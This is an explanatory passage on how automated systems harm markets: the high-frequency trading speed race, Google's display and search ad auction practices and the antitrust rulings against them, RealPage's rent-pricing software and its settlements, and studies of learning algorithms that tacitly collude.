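The race for speed is harder to stop because no firm can safely drop out. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.02. The futures price jumps, and everyone watching can see the fund is now worth $100.12. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer while four fast traders send orders to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a trader's order arrives first, that trader gains 10 cents a share, or $100, and the market maker loses the same amount.

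If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race four times in five, which costs it an average of $80 per jump. It has to recover this from its other customers, including investors who have never heard of the race. If there is one jump for every 40 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, the market maker must earn an extra $2 on each trade, or a fifth of a cent per share.

Any of the five could improve its odds by buying a faster connection. If the others do the same, each is back to one chance in five, and all have paid for new equipment. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a 2010 private investment of $300 million in a cable that carried data between Chicago and the New York area a few thousandths of a second faster.

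Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this with exchange data accurate to the millisecond. They compared the E-mini in Chicago with a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index, the S&P 500. Over an hour the two prices move almost exactly together, but over a few milliseconds one often moves before the other, and a fast trader can profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Competition had made the winners faster, but the profit on each gap hardly changed. The gaps were worth about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

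Ordinary market data record who won a race between high-frequency traders but not who lost, so it is hard to be sure there was a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using every message sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race per minute in each of the 100 largest British stocks. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, and races made up about a fifth of trading.

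The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. Together, the races worked like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because it extends results from one exchange to markets with different rules and traders.

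### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is the frequent batch auction. An exchange would collect messages for, say, a tenth of a second, instead of handling them one by one, and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at a single price.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the next auction. A trader one millisecond faster would benefit only if the futures price jumped in the last millisecond of the interval, which is one time in a hundred. Even then, the four fast traders would have to bid against each other for the 1,000 shares, which would push the price close to $100.12 and leave the market maker with almost no loss. In their letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues add that batch auctions might also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each price.

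An exchange that switched alone would take a commercial risk. Its customers would have to wait for each auction while other exchanges traded continuously, and it would lose some of the rent fast traders pay for space beside its computers.

The SEC did approve a milder remedy in June 2016, when it allowed the trading platform IEX to become an exchange even though IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. During the delay, IEX can update certain orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market, so a fast trader cannot trade against them at an old price. The delay doesn't protect an ordinary offer like the market maker's, because the message cancelling it has to pass through the same coil. Investors could avoid some races by choosing IEX, but the approval did not restrict racing anywhere else.

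Defenders of fast trading are probably right that it has made markets cheaper and more efficient than they were under the human dealers whom programs replaced. The SEC made a similar point in its flash-order proposal, saying that competition among short-term traders can narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues instead compare today's market with one that has the same programs but no race. Fast traders could have cut costs a great deal since the 1990s and still be charging 50 pence more than they need to on a £10,000 trade.

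No regulator appears to have required exchanges to end the race, so this too is an open case. The race had begun by 2005, according to the Budish data. Recognition arguably came in January 2020, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published the first version of the Aquilina study, though as research and not official policy. Those dates give a recognition lag of about fifteen years and a total lag of more than twenty so far. Some of the delay may reflect a reasonable judgement that a cost of half a basis point does not justify rebuilding every exchange.

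The SEC (2026) has proposed changes to Regulation NMS, including repealing the rule that generally stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. Brokers could then give more weight to speed, fees and other costs when choosing where to trade, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). That might help an exchange that held batch auctions, since brokers would have more freedom to wait for an auction. But Parker Poe also warns that traders might have less reason to display their prices, which was the SEC's main worry about flash orders.

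### Programs that learn to hold back

Coscia and Sarao knew what their programs were for, but a program that learns by trial and error may find a harmful strategy that nobody asked for. The economist Winston Dou and colleagues have produced this in a series of simulations, which Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) summarize in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*.

In the first, several simulated traders each have some information about what an asset is worth. If they all buy heavily, the price soon reflects that information and their profits disappear. Each earns more if they all hold back, because the price then moves less. Programs that had not been programmed to do this, and could not communicate, learned to hold back and earned more than competition should have allowed.

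The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. Some learned to treat a large price move as a sign that another trader had stopped being cautious, and responded by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable to abandon caution. Others gave up on aggressive trading too soon after early losses. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $30 half the time and loses $10 half the time, while a cautious trade always earns $5. The aggressive trade earns more on average, $10, but one program in four will lose on its first two attempts and may then drop the strategy for good. If enough programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit from it. In both cases prices carried less information, and other investors found it harder to trade.

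In later simulations, the simulated traders' behavior came closer to manipulation. Those that could plan ahead learned to create price bubbles and profit from them when enough other traders were following the trend. In some conditions, though, programs with unreliable information failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable.

None of this is clear evidence about real markets. Azzutti noted the lack of such evidence in 2024, and in November 2026 Aldridge and Krawciw still relied on simulations for learned collusion. Their real-world precedents involved strategies that people had designed, such as those of the quantitative funds whose forced sales spread losses to similar funds in August 2007. Simulated markets also have far fewer traders and strategies than real ones, so a new competitor is less likely to disrupt collusion. But learned collusion may be hard to spot in real markets, because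 two funds whose programs have learned to hold back look much like two cautious funds. An outsider can see their trades but not the information each program had when it made them.

Even if a program were proven to have learned spoofing by itself, that might not be illegal. The ban on spoofing applies only if somebody intended to cancel the orders. At Coscia's trial, the programmer could tell the jury what Coscia had asked for, but the owner of a program that learned to spoof by itself might have asked only for a profit.

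## Automated auctions for online advertising, to 2026

In online display advertising (the banners and boxes on ordinary websites), Google ran the largest exchange, the software that most large publishers used to sell their space, and a tool that small advertisers used to buy it. A stock exchange, by contrast, does not usually also act as broker for both the buyer and the seller. Like the airlines that owned reservation systems, Google could steer business towards itself. It could also change prices inside the auction, where its customers could not see the changes.

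### How a website sells an ad while the page loads

When someone opens a page on a news site, the publisher's ad server, which manages its advertising space, sends one or more exchanges a description of the empty slot, the publisher's pricing rules and the reader, identified by a code. Advertisers' buying tools look up data about the reader, calculate what showing her an ad is worth and send back bids. The exchange ignores late bids and passes the highest remaining bid to the ad server, which compares it with any other offers and displays the winning ad. The process takes a fraction of a second, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (2022).

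In that case, a group of states said that Google's exchange, AdX, handled about 11 billion display ads a day. Google got its ad server, later called DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), when it bought DoubleClick in 2008. It persuaded the Federal Trade Commission to allow the purchase partly by arguing that competing ad servers would limit its prices. According to the states, every competitor Google named has since left the market. By 2025 Google had 91% of the market for publisher ad servers, as PPC Land reported in *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), and AdX usually kept 20% of the price of each ad.

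A publisher wants its ad server to get a high price, an advertiser wants its buying tool to get a low one, and both need the exchange to be fair. A company that runs all three can often earn more by favouring its own exchange than by serving either customer as well as it can.

### Two second-price auctions

Search engines sell the ads beside their results in a generalized second-price auction. The engine multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the chance that a searcher will click, ranks the ads by the product, and charges each advertiser just enough to keep its place.

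Suppose three florists compete for two slots:

| Florist | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 5% | 20 cents | Second slot, pays $2.40 |
| B | $3 | 8% | 24 cents | Top slot, pays $2.50 |
| C | $2 | 6% | 12 cents | No slot |

B wins the top slot although A bid more, because more people click on B's ad. B needs to bid $2.50 to stay ahead of A, because 8% of that equals A's score of 20 cents. A needs to bid only $2.40 to stay ahead of C, whose score is 12 cents.

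A display auction with a single slot is simpler. AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* gives an example in which one advertiser bids $20 per thousand views and another bids $16. The first wins and pays the other's bid, $16. This rule lets advertisers simply bid what the ad is worth to them, because a lower bid would not reduce the price they pay when they win and might make them lose an ad they wanted.

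All of this depends on the auctioneer using the real second bid. Advertisers could not check that it did, because they never saw the other bids.

### Changing the bids, the fee and the reserve price

Google launched Project Bernanke in 2013. According to the states, it withheld the second-highest bid and spent the money this saved on other auctions.

Suppose the earlier bids of $20 and $16 both came through Google's tool for small advertisers, now called Google Ads, while a competing tool bid $10. The publisher should have received $16, before fees. Under Bernanke, Google Ads left out the $16 bid, so the publisher received $10. The advertiser still paid $16, and the remaining $6 went into a pool. In a later auction on another site, the best Google Ads bid might be $9 and the competing tool's $11. Google could raise the Google Ads bid to $12 and win at $11, charging its advertiser $9 and taking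 the other $2 from the pool.

The first publisher loses $6 in this example. The second gains $2, because without the inflated bid its slot would have sold to the competing tool for $9. The competing tool loses an auction it should have won and has no way to find out why. The public learned of the project in April 2021, more than seven years after it began, when Google filed a court document without properly blacking out the details. A Google spokesperson later called the states' complaint "still full of inaccuracies" (AdExchanger, *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue*).

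The second programme, dynamic revenue sharing, varied Google's fee. Suppose a publisher will accept no less than $10 and the best bid on AdX is $12. After the usual 20% fee, the publisher would get $9.60, so there would be no sale. If Google cuts its fee to $2, the publisher gets its $10 and AdX wins the slot. In a later version, Google made up the difference by taking more than 20% from other sales where the bids were high enough to allow it. Google was using the programme by 2015 and told publishers about it in 2016.

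Lowering a fee to win a single sale is competition. But AdX had an advantage because it often knew the price it had to beat, while the other exchanges had to set their fees without knowing it. A publisher who saw AdX win so often might also conclude that AdX attracted better bidders.

Reserve price optimization, which Google also began in 2015, used each buyer's past bids to set a separate minimum price for that buyer. Under the second-price rule, an advertiser who regularly bid $20 for slots where the next bid was $6 would pay $6. Based on those past bids, the software could set a reserve of $15 for that advertiser alone and collect an extra $9. Advertisers who followed the usual advice to bid what the ad was worth therefore gave the auctioneer the information it needed to charge them more. Google announced the feature in May 2016, about a year after it started.

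When Google asked Judge Kevin Castel to dismiss the states' federal claims in 2022, he let the claims about Bernanke and the variable fee proceed but dismissed the one about reserve prices. The distinction makes sense under antitrust law, where the main test is whether a company has shut out its competitors. Google used Bernanke to win auctions that other buying tools would have won, whereas a personal reserve price mostly moved money from advertisers to publishers, with a share for Google. That can still harm advertisers, particularly if Google had told them it was running an ordinary second-price auction.

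Castel had to assume at that stage that the states' factual allegations were true. He warned that cases "often look very different when evidence from both sides is considered".

### The publishers' workaround

Publishers noticed something was wrong long before any authority did. In the early 2010s, an ad server typically offered a slot to one exchange at a time, starting with the one that had paid the most on average in the past. Google let its exchange, AdX, make a live bid before the others were offered the slot, an advantage known as "first look".

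Suppose a rival exchange has been paying an average of $2, and AdX has a buyer at $2.50. DFP sells the slot to AdX without getting a live bid from the rival, which may have had a buyer willing to pay $6 for this particular reader. If so, the publisher loses about $3.50 and doesn't know it.

From about 2014, publishers began to use header bidding, in which code in a page's header asked several exchanges for live bids at once, before DFP ran its own process. It slowed pages down and needed engineers to maintain it, so publishers probably would not have adopted it if they had trusted the existing auction. The states said that about 70% of major US publishers were using it by 2016. Prebid, a free open-source version, became the industry standard.

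Header bidding also gave Google a new advantage. Publishers still used DFP to make the final choice, so they passed it the best header bid, and DFP gave that figure to AdX as the price to beat. If a rival had bid $6 and AdX had a buyer willing to pay $9, AdX could win at $6.01. Index Exchange, a competitor that sued Google in November 2025, compared this "last look" to opening the envelope with the winning bid inside and then bidding last.

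Google responded to header bidding in other ways too. Under Project Poirot, which began in 2017, its tool for large advertisers, DV360, cut their bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while sending full bids to AdX, according to Index Exchange. Google said it did this because some exchanges claimed to run second-price auctions but charged winners more than the second bid. An advertiser who must pay its own bid should bid less than the ad is worth, and a buying tool that ignored this would serve its customers badly. But the policy also took business from AdX's competitors, and its effect on them depended on whether the cuts were larger than the advertisers' interests required. Castel let the states' claim about Poirot go ahead in 2022 but dismissed a similar claim by private plaintiffs in *SkinnySchool LLC et al v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York,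 2024).

In 2019 Google switched its display auction to a first-price format, in which winners pay what they bid, and gave up last look. It also introduced unified pricing rules. Publishers had been able to set a higher minimum for AdX than for other exchanges, say $5 against $3, to offset Google's advantages or to avoid depending on it. Under the new rules, they had to set the same minimum for every exchange. Google presented the change as a simplification.

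### The cases against Google's display business

The main official steps were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | US state attorneys general announce a joint inquiry into Google, with advertising as its main subject |
| December 2020 | Ten states, led by Texas, sue |
| June 2021 | France's competition authority fines Google €220 million and makes its promises to open up its tools binding |
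| June 2021 | The European Commission opens a formal inquiry |
| January 2023 | The Department of Justice and several states sue in Virginia |
| April 2025 | A federal judge in Virginia finds that Google broke the law |
| September 2025 | The Commission fines Google €2.95 billion |
| September 2026 | The Virginia judge decides on remedies and refuses a breakup |

The Virginia case was tried over 15 days in September 2024, according to the Department of Justice (2025). On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied the two products together. Publishers had to use DFP to get live bids from AdX and, through it, reach the many small advertisers who used Google Ads, so switching to another ad server meant giving up much of their income. The judge also condemned first look, last look and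 the unified pricing rules.

Google had argued that a market limited to ads on ordinary websites was artificially narrow, because it also competed for advertising money with social networks, shopping sites and apps. It also said that the law did not require it to make its products work equally well with those of its competitors. The court rejected both arguments, but found that the government had failed to prove that Google monopolized a third market, for the networks through which advertisers buy ads, or that its purchase of DoubleClick had been anticompetitive.

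Google had also won several points in New York. The states' most dramatic allegation concerned a 2018 agreement known inside Google as Jedi Blue. They claimed that Google gave Facebook advantages in its auctions so that Facebook would stop supporting header bidding. Castel dismissed that claim, along with those about encrypted user codes and Google's own substitute for header bidding. In October 2025, though, he ruled that Google could not contest Brinkema's findings again in private plaintiffs' suits for damages, as PPC Land's *Court clears path for private damages in Google ad tech cases* (2025) explains.

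Teads, an advertising company, brought one such suit in August 2026. It claims that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad views between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on all exchanges as its competitors do. Its estimate measures sales lost by exchanges, not money lost by publishers or the public.

### The remedy: new rules, same owner

The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP. If competition had not recovered after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP too. In May 2025, Google (2025) offered instead to share AdX's live bids with other ad servers, drop the unified pricing rules, promise not to rebuild first look or last look, and accept a monitor for three years. It later extended the proposed monitoring period to six years.

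On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected a sale and adopted most of the behavioural rules that the two sides had proposed. She saw no obvious buyer, since a company like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She also thought that the market might change before a sale was complete, that small publishers who used DFP for free might suffer, and that appeals would delay any relief for years, while new rules could begin to work within a year.

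ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Google also argued a breakup would endanger technology handling 55 million requests per second. The risk of disruption is real, and it illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. If the Federal Trade Commission had blocked the DoubleClick purchase, nobody would have had to separate the two systems.

The order goes further than Google's first offer. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, send live AdX bids to competing ad servers, and disclose how its auctions work. Google Ads may no longer discriminate against other exchanges when it bids. The obligations last six years, under a court-appointed monitor.

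Critics doubt that this will be enough. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, points out that Brinkema left DV360, the tool for large advertisers, out of the data-sharing rules and rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. Montoya also complains that the judge played down evidence that Google invented a new tactic whenever it retired an old one and had violated remedies that other countries imposed. Government lawyers had warned that Google could go on manipulating its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect".

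American Airlines agreed to stop using ticket dates in the airlines' fare database to send signals, and the government later accused it of using travel dates instead. Google has more room to work around restrictions than American did, because an auction has many more settings than a fare filing and changes billions of times a day. But the monitor will be able to watch the system while it runs, whereas nobody could observe the airlines' intentions. How well the monitoring works will depend largely on whether the monitor has enough engineers.

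Appeals could still change the result. Brinkema's ruling set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). On 16 September the Department of Justice said it was still considering its options. These included challenging the refusal to break up Google, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

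In Europe, Google may still have to sell part of its advertising business. The Commission fined Google for conduct from 2014 to 2025 and ordered it to stop favouring its own services. The Commission also thought that only such a sale would solve the problem, as Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. In November 2025 Google proposed rules much like the American ones, and in January 2026 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision.

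If the harm began with first look in 2010, the recognition lag was about nine years. The response lag in the United States was about seven years, counting to the ruling of September 2026, for a total of sixteen. France had a binding settlement in force after eleven years. The conduct was much the same in both countries, but Google was willing to negotiate promises with the French authority, while it fought the American cases through full trials. The extra five years in the United States therefore had little to do with understanding the technology. The French order applied only in France, so it did not help American publishers.

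### Raising the price of a search ad

Google's search auctions came up in a different lawsuit, which the Department of Justice filed in October 2020. The suit was mainly about the billions of dollars that Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. To show that Google had monopoly power, the government also examined how the company priced text ads, and Judge Amit Mehta made detailed findings about that pricing in August 2024.

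Google's staff had several ways to raise prices without changing the basic auction. One, called squashing, raised the runner-up's score. In the florists' auction, B pays $2.50 because A has a 5% chance of a click. If Google treats that chance as 5.5%, A's score rises to 22 cents and B pays $2.75, which is 10% more for the same slot and clicks. Another method sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, so an advertiser that wanted to be sure of first place had to bid well above the runner-up.

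Mehta found that Google used such changes to raise prices in small steps, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the normal ups and downs of an auction. He also found that Google did not consider what competing search engines charged when it raised its prices. Google replied that prices rose because its ads had become more useful, but Mehta was not persuaded.

These findings describe gradual harm unusually well. An advertiser whose costs rose 10% might have blamed a new competitor, a busy season or its own badly written ad. It could not see A's true score, so it could not tell that the auctioneer was the cause.

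However, Mehta ruled that Google broke the law through the contracts that protected its monopoly. He did not rule that tuning the auctions was itself illegal, and US law generally lets a monopolist charge what it likes. Google also won on the wider market for all search advertising, where he found it lacked monopoly power.

His remedy did address the tuning. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2 September 2025), he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but required it to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Disclosure may not lower prices, since an advertiser who learns that a click costs more has few alternatives, but it should at least make price increases harder to pass off as chance.

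The Department of Justice and a group of states appealed on 3 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google also appealed. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October.

### When competing bidders share an agency

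So far the auctioneer has caused the harm, but bidders can also cause it by holding prices down, and automated bidding has made this easier. Many advertisers leave their bids to a marketing agency, and the same agency often works for several competitors.

Suppose the top ad slot gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80, whichever ads fill them. Advertiser A bids $4 a click, B bids $3 and C bids $1. A takes the top slot and pays $3 a click, or $300. B takes the second and pays $1 a click, or $80. Then A and B hire the same agency, which lowers B's bid to $1.10. The ads keep their positions and B still pays $80, but A's bill falls to $110, which halves the search engine's revenue from $380 to $190.

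This can happen without A and B talking to each other. If the agency's software is designed to cut the total cost for all the agency's clients, it might coordinate without an instruction to do so.

Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, looked for this effect in data on nearly 40 million Google search keywords. They studied mergers between agencies, which can suddenly place competing advertisers with the same agency. The average rise in concentration from these mergers cut Google's revenue by about 11%. Agencies may also save money by bidding more skilfully, which does not reduce competition. Studying mergers helps to separate the effect of skill from that of weaker competition, though not perfectly, because a merged agency may have better data as well as more clients.

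Separate programs might also learn to bid low without sharing anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated auctions between simple programs that learn by trial and error. The programs learned to compete in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they often settled on bids well below what the slot was worth to them. A program can win a first-price auction by outbidding its opponent by the smallest possible increment, so after a round of experiments the programs can drift back to low bids together. When the researchers told the programs the lowest bid that would have won, they bid more competitively. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display auctions to a first-price format. As with the simulated stock traders, it is unclear how often this happens in real markets.

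No regulator appears to have acted against competing advertisers for bidding through a shared agency or algorithm. The Federal Trade Commission restricted the large agency group Omnicom when it bought its competitor Interpublic in 2025, but the order was about agencies steering money away from publishers for political reasons, not ad prices.

There may be good reasons for this inaction. In search, the immediate victim is Google, which sees every bid and can respond by raising its reserve prices. Reserve prices, which the states attacked in the display market, are a standard defence against bidders who hold back. If a monopolist has been overcharging advertisers, an agency that negotiates lower prices may also bring them closer to the competitive level. There is more reason for concern in display advertising, where low bids also cost publishers money and small publishers lack Google's data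 and engineers.

Google's bidding software makes the two kinds of harm harder to separate. Many advertisers now give Google a target, such as a maximum cost per sale, and let it choose each bid. Competing advertisers then share an algorithm, but it belongs to Google, which runs the auction and earns more when they pay more. If the software bid a little too high, an advertiser who still met its target would have no reason to complain.

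## Pricing software for rents, fuel and air fares, to 2026

Software can push up rents and petrol prices in two ways. Competing sellers may give their private data to the same vendor, whose program then recommends a price to each of them. Or each seller may run its own program, and the programs may learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. US authorities have acted against a shared vendor, about twenty years after landlords began using its software. They do not appear to have acted against separate programs that learn to keep prices high, and it is doubtful that US law forbids this.

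### Why undercutting stops

Suppose two landlords own identical buildings of 100 flats on the same street. The table shows what one of them earns in a month, depending on the rents both charge.

| Own rent | Rival charges $2,000 | Rival charges $1,950 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $188,000 (94 flats let) | $182,000 (91 let) |
| $1,950 | $193,050 (99 let) | $185,250 (95 let) |

The landlord earns more by charging $1,950, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both cut their rents, which saves their tenants $50 a month. Each landlord then earns $185,250, instead of the $188,000 each would have earned if neither had cut.

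A vendor that advises both landlords can spare them this by recommending $2,000 to each, and the landlords need never speak to each other.

Separate programs can reach the same result if they react quickly. Suppose each program checks the other building's advertised rent every day and matches any cut the next morning. A landlord who cuts then gains at a rate of $5,050 a month for a single day, or about $170. After that, the landlord earns $2,750 a month less than before for as long as both rents stay down. A program that tried a few cuts and kept score would soon give them up. (Real rents mostly change when a lease ends, which slows all of this down.)

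### What RealPage's software knew

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US seller of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. Its products are YieldStar, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and Lease Rent Options (LRO). In November 2025 RealPage said that landlords had used its software for "over two decades", so they were using it by 2005 at the latest. One of YieldStar's developers, Jeffrey Roper, had worked at Alaska Airlines in the 1980s, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Alaska was later one of the eight airlines in the fare database case.

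The Department of Justice says AIRM and YieldStar used landlords' confidential records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software took the records directly from the programs that landlords used to collect rent and manage leases. LRO relied on figures that landlords typed in themselves, which had sometimes included rivals' private data.

AIRM uses three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building, and the other two predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at the building, then recommends a rent for each floor plan and a price for each flat. RealPage trained the models on many landlords' data. According to the government's complaint, in the Federal Register (2025), the software also used rivals' private data, including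 their future occupancy, when it priced individual flats.

A landlord can look up the rents a rival advertises, but usually not the rents its tenants agree to or how many of its flats will be empty next month. A landlord with six empty flats might cut the rent in case the building across the street is about to do the same, but has less reason to cut if it knows that the other building is full. According to the Justice Department, a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could help identify where it might have "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day".

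The software also contained "guardrails", rules that overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up. To get its recommendations accepted, RealPage made them quicker to accept than to decline. Landlords could also let the software accept them automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers encouraged landlords to follow them. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of the recommendations, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage algorithm could be driving up rents* (2022).

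### How the case began

ProPublica brought this harm to regulators' attention in October 2022, when it published its investigation of RealPage. Tenants began suing within days, and by the end of November the Department of Justice had reportedly opened an inquiry. The department had examined RealPage once before, in 2017, when it allowed the company to buy LRO, its main competitor.

ProPublica cited the case of Kaylee Hutchinson, a renter in Boston. Early in the pandemic, her building's staff insisted that the market rate for her flat was 6.5% more than she was paying, although people were leaving the city. A few weeks later she saw a newly vacant flat in the same building advertised for less, and moved into it. She wondered whether an algorithm explained the staff's inflexibility, but she had no way to check. Her landlord was a RealPage client and had not told her.

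The department and a group of states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024, and added six large landlords as defendants on 7 January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared private data through RealPage's software and agreed to use the software to align their prices, and that RealPage had monopolized the market for rent-setting software. As in the fare database case, the evidence included written statements about what the software was for. One landlord wrote that the product used other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and added, "That's classic price fixing".

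If recognition came with the inquiry of November 2022, the recognition lag was at least seventeen years. That figure may be unfair to the authorities, because the software could do little to weaken competition until many landlords in the same city used it. In January 2025 North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, as WSOC-TV reported. It would be better to measure the lag from when the software reached that share, but no date for this is on record.

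### The federal settlement

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice on 24 November 2025, without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them, so the response lag was about three years and the total lag at least twenty. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

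The settlement has separate rules for recommending rents and for training the models behind the recommendations. The software may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable data, the software may use data from a building in another metropolitan area.

RealPage may still train its models on landlords' private data if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from a current lease. Only about 7% of leases last longer than a year, so the Justice Department treats data at least 16 months old as safe. The current models must not distinguish between areas within a state, and future models trained on private data must not distinguish between any parts of the country. Those future models therefore cannot detect that landlords in one city are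 refusing to lower rents.

Other terms require any guardrail on price changes to be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord to set its own. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation and must choose their own conditions for automatic acceptance. RealPage may not call rival buildings for private figures or host discussions of pricing strategy among landlords. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

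Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" he said, according to Common Dreams. The settlement does not stop competitors from using the same program, and in the example of the two landlords, a vendor could use advertised rents alone to recommend $2,000 to both. RealPage told customers that it was essentially committing to changes it had been making for more than a year.

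But the department might have lost a broader case. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected customers' claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. The customers did not claim that the software passed confidential data between hotels. If other courts adopt that reasoning, sharing a vendor will be unlawful mainly when private data is involved.

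### The landlords, the states and the tenants

Several of the landlords have settled separately. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. The department filed another with Willow Bridge in July 2026. Greystar, the largest of these companies, manages more than 820,000 rental units, Courthouse News reported when a judge approved its federal settlement. Greystar and LivCor also agreed to pay $7 million each in settlements with nine states.

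The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would restrict substitutes for RealPage. The company could not collect rivals' private figures by telephone, text message, shared spreadsheet or industry meeting. Its own pricing program could not combine data from buildings with different owners, even though Willow Bridge manages them all. Without that second rule, a big management company could do internally much of what RealPage did for its customers.

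The nine states are still suing RealPage. The company argued that the federal settlement left them nothing to sue over, but the states disputed this in a filing (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Around the end of September 2026, a court refused to dismiss the suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The District of Columbia is suing separately, and a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

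Tenants have won the most money, through class-action settlements that a federal court in Tennessee approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented a flat in a building licensed to use the software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, and they have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The companies that settled deny any wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether they fixed rents.

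The fund is small compared with the government's estimate of the harm. In December 2024 President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through pricing software had cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for each flat priced with it. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Calder-Wang and Kim, puts the figure at about $25 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been if landlords had competed normally, which nobody can observe.

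### The landlords' defence

RealPage and its customers say that the software gives advice and the landlord decides. They also say that the company combined and anonymized the private data, and that using it lowered rents. The rents tenants agree to are typically lower than the advertised ones, so a program that used only advertised rents would overestimate market rents. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects", as ProPublica reported.

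This is partly true. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents in buildings using pricing software rose faster in booms and fell faster in downturns. A landlord who prices well in a downturn fills more flats, which helps tenants too. Hutchinson's story partly fits this account, because her building offered the vacant flat for less.

But the same study found that rents were higher and occupancy lower where more landlords used the software. Weaker competition would have that effect, but better pricing by each landlord alone would not obviously do so. The point about advertised rents is not conclusive either, because a program can start from an accurate estimate of the market and still indicate to a landlord that its rivals have no reason to cut rents.

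Some of the evidence against the landlords is weaker than it sounds. Prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. The increase is hard to judge without knowing how much other rents in the area rose in that time.

### Posters on Amazon

In an earlier and much easier case, the Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with fixing prices on 6 April 2015. He and other sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters from September 2013 to January 2014, and he had written code that made his pricing software set prices according to the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 criminal fine.

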